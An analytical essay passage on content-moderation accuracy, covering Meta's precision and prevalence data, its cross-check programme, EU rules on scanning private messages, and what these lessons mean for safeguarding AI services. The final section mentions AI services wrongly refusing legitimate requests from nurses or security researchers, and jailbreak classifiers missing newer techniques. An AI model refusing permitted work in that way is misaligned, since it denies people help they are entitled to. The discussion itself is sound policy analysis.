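SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights organisation, objected that mistakes had fallen partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations. Removing fewer posts does reduce mistakes, even if accuracy stays the same. Suppose a platform removes a million posts a day, 15% of them wrongly. If it halves its removals at the same accuracy, mistakes fall from 150,000 to 75,000 a day, but 425,000 more harmful posts stay up. Meta's removals did fall in some categories. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta removed 3.4 million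 pieces of content for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018.

A platform doesn't improve its precision, the share of its removals that are correct, just by removing less. Meta estimates precision by having reviewers check samples of the content it has acted on (Meta, *Precision*, 2025). Precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By mid-2026 it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram (Meta, *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, 2026).

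If the December 2024 estimate is comparable, the share of Facebook removals that were mistaken has fallen from 10–20% to about 9%. So accuracy has probably improved, but by much less than the 75% fall in the number of US mistakes might suggest. Unless accuracy improved far more in the United States than elsewhere, much of that fall came from removing fewer posts.

Meta estimates how much harmful content people still see by measuring prevalence, the share of content views that are of violating content. Prevalence stayed about the same in most categories but rose for violent and graphic content on Facebook.

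| Period | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January–March 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Changes in how reviewers label samples |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
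| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Violent content is now about three times as prevalent as it was before the policy change, an increase of roughly 1,400 views in every million. The policy doesn't explain all of the increase, because the change in labelling also affected the measurement. But Meta attributes part of the increase in the first half of 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes.

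The later figures are better evidence that proactive detection matters. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the fall of about a fifth at the end of 2025 to adjustments to detection. In the first half of 2026, Meta used language models to close gaps in its detection of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook. The prevalence of that content fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, while overall precision stayed above 90%.

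An average over all views also hides harm to particular people. A bullied teenager may see dozens of abusive posts that hardly affect Facebook's overall prevalence. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who specialised in online harassment, told Fortune (2025) that he worried more about the reliance on user reports for bullying and self-harm than about the end of fact-checking. Reports also tend to come late, and Meta says most views happen when a post is fresh. Meta made an exception for teenagers and still hides bullying from them without waiting for a report.

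### Extra review for selected accounts

Meta's cross-check programme delayed enforcement for a list of accounts, including those of governments, media organisations, celebrities and business partners. Meta usually removed an ordinary user's post immediately if it appeared to break the rules, but it left a listed account's post up while staff reviewed it again. The post could go through as many as five reviews, and any reviewer who found it acceptable could end the process and leave it online.

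The Oversight Board published its opinion on the programme in December 2022, after the Wall Street Journal revealed how the programme worked. Meta aimed to complete the first extra review within 12 to 120 hours, depending on severity. In practice, a final decision took more than five days on average and about 12 days for posts from the United States, and one post waited in the queue for 222 days.

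The delay could do serious harm. A Brazilian football star with more than 100 million followers posted a video showing intimate images of another person without their consent. It stayed online for over a day, and an internal review found that users viewed it 56 million times. Meta blamed a backlog. The board couldn't see why such a post hadn't reached the front of the queue if Meta was ranking posts by severity at all.

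Extra review also prevented many wrongful removals. Reviewers found that 30% to 90% of the flagged posts from listed accounts broke no rule, depending on the period. For every 1,000 of these posts, the programme therefore saved 300 to 900 legitimate ones and left 100 to 700 harmful ones visible until reviewers reached them.

In 2021, Meta began to extend the programme to other users. An algorithm selected posts for a second look based on the probability of a mistake, the post's likely reach, the sensitivity of the topic and the account, and the severity of the penalty. Reviewers reversed about 80% of the initial decisions they examined, and later about 70%. This shows that targeted review can find a lot of errors, but it doesn't mean that most of Meta's removals were wrong, because the algorithm was designed to select likely mistakes.

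But reviewers had to review posts from the listed accounts first. If they didn't reach an ordinary user's post within two to four days, Meta carried out the original penalty without a second review. Suppose reviewers didn't reach 1,000 posts in time and only half of those were legitimate, a lower share than reviewers normally found. Then 500 people would have been wrongly penalised even though the algorithm had already flagged their cases as possible mistakes.

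The board concluded that cross-check served Meta's business interests more directly than its stated aim of protecting important voices. Meta also couldn't show that the programme made decisions more accurate. The board recommended hiding posts with severe violations while review continued, and reviewing speech important for human rights in a separate queue, so that it wouldn't compete with business partners' posts for reviewers.

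### Scanning private messages in Europe

Private messages are more like AI conversations than public posts are, because no bystanders see them. European Union lawmakers disagree about whether services should be allowed to scan everyone's messages for child sexual abuse material or be required to scan only suspects' messages.

EU privacy law restricts such scanning, but a temporary exception lets services do it voluntarily. The previous exception expired on April 3, 2026 (CADE, *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection*, 2026). On July 23, the Council, which represents national governments, adopted a replacement that runs until April 3, 2028. It lets companies scan services such as Outlook, Gmail and Instagram (Kurier, *EU einig bei „Chatkontrolle“*, 2026). It doesn't cover end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, so WhatsApp and Signal remain exempt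 (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026).

Negotiations on a permanent law continue. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) describes the central dispute as a choice between voluntary scanning of all users and compulsory scanning of suspects. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against general scanning, reports that talks on September 29 ended without a deal. In *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update* (2026), he credits Parliament with resisting permanent mass scanning.

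The Council of the EU argues that voluntary scanning helps to identify victims, gives investigators evidence and stops abusive material from spreading further, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026). The centre-right EPP Group in Parliament called the gap after the old rules expired an "unprecedented online blind spot". Critics consider the scanning ineffective and a form of mass control, according to n-tv's *Meta & Co. dürfen in der EU bald wieder private Chats durchsuchen* (2026).

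Scanning only suspects' messages would spare nearly everyone else, but investigators would first need a reason for suspicion, such as information from a victim, an informant or an earlier investigation. This approach would miss an offender who had left no such trace, whereas scanning all messages might catch them the first time they sent a known image. General scanning also has a gap, because offenders can learn from the news which apps are exempt, without having to probe them.

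Police figures give some idea of the errors. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received about 206,000 reports from the US clearing house in 2024 and judged that about 48% weren't relevant under German criminal law. The reports also cover online content other than messages, and some may correctly identify material that is legal in Germany, so 48% isn't the error rate of message scanning. The figure also doesn't measure how much abuse the scanners miss. But even a report that isn't relevant can bring a private picture or conversation to the attention of the police.

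### Why published error rates are hard to compare

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. Platforms have had to use a common template for data collected since July 2025, but two error rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing. Figures that Meta and YouTube published voluntarily show how much the choice of sample matters.

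| Published figure | Cases it covers |
|---|---|
| About 9% of removals on Facebook were wrong (2026) | A sample of content that Meta acted on |
| 50% of appeals on YouTube succeeded (2020) | Only removals that uploaders appealed |
| About 70% of initial decisions were reversed in cross-check (2022) | Only posts that an algorithm selected for a second look |

Of these numbers, the first comes closest to an error rate for all removals, but it leaves out the harmful posts that Meta failed to remove. The numbers don't show that Facebook is more accurate than YouTube was, or that Meta's moderation has improved eightfold since 2022.

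Automation rates can mislead in a similar way. YouTube's software was the first to detect 95% of the videos removed in spring 2020, but the share of all harmful videos it detected is unknown, because YouTube can't count the ones that nobody found. The software also doesn't necessarily make the final decision on videos it detects. In the second quarter of 2019, it first flagged over 87% of removed videos, but YouTube normally sent such videos to human reviewers then. Comparisons of companies under the Digital Services Act therefore have to separate automatic detection from automatic removal. They also have to leave out spam, which can far outnumber every other category.

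### What carries over to AI services

Harmful requests to AI services are rare, like violations on social media platforms. If a service's harmful requests are rarer than violations on Facebook, a classifier similar to Meta's will have lower precision than the figure Meta reports.

Both kinds of service also have trouble with context. According to the Oversight Board, Meta removed images about breast cancer symptoms as nudity and a news report about the Taliban as support for a banned organisation. People who repost abuse to condemn it can lose their posts because the text is the same as the abuser's. Similarly, an AI service may wrongly refuse to help a nurse or a security researcher. In both cases, a low average error rate can hide frequent mistakes that affect a small group.

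Moderation errors can also burden speakers of some languages more than others. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* warns that moderation with weak language skills can wrongly remove content and miss violations. It recommends that platforms continually test their systems on the users most at risk. An AI developer could run similar tests and report false alarms and misses separately for each language and profession.

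Verified access could have the same problem as cross-check. Anthropic and OpenAI base their programmes on legitimate need and identity checks, but a developer might still be tempted to approve a large customer more readily than an independent researcher. To check for this, the developer could compare misuse and wrongful blocks among approved users with those among similar applicants it rejected.

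Some of the platforms' best tools are much less useful to an AI service. Hash matching can recognise a known illegal image that a user uploads, but a harmful request can be worded in many ways, and the AI's answer is usually new. The nearest equivalent is a classifier trained on a known jailbreak, such as the one Anthropic built after Amazon's report, but it hasn't been trained on techniques invented later.

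User reports are an even poorer substitute for scanning. When a user asks for harmful help and gets it, nobody else sees the exchange, and the user has no reason to complain. Complaints will come mostly from users whose harmless requests were refused, so the developer will hear about false alarms far more often than misses. If it adjusts its classifiers in response to complaints, it will tend to loosen them too much. For most serious misuse, Meta's policy of waiting for a report would amount to no check at all. Reports are more useful when the harm falls on the user, such as when an agent deletes their files.

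Cross-check left suspect posts online during review, so the public was exposed to them in the meantime. An AI service can instead hold back an answer until it has been checked, but this delays users who may have asked legitimate questions. A delay of ten seconds might be acceptable, but 12 days would be as bad as a refusal. Holding back answers is therefore practical mainly with automated checks, since human reviewers rarely decide within seconds.

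The greatest difference between moderating a platform and safeguarding an AI model is how much harm a single miss can do. On a platform, the damage from an abusive post usually grows with the number of people who see it, so prevalence is a reasonable measure of success, and removing the post after an hour still prevents later views. If an AI model gives someone the missing step for a biological weapon, one view is enough, and deleting the answer afterwards does not help. A developer's reported prevalence of harmful answers could stay at 1 in 100 million whether the one answer described a minor fraud or a way to make a pathogen spread more easily.
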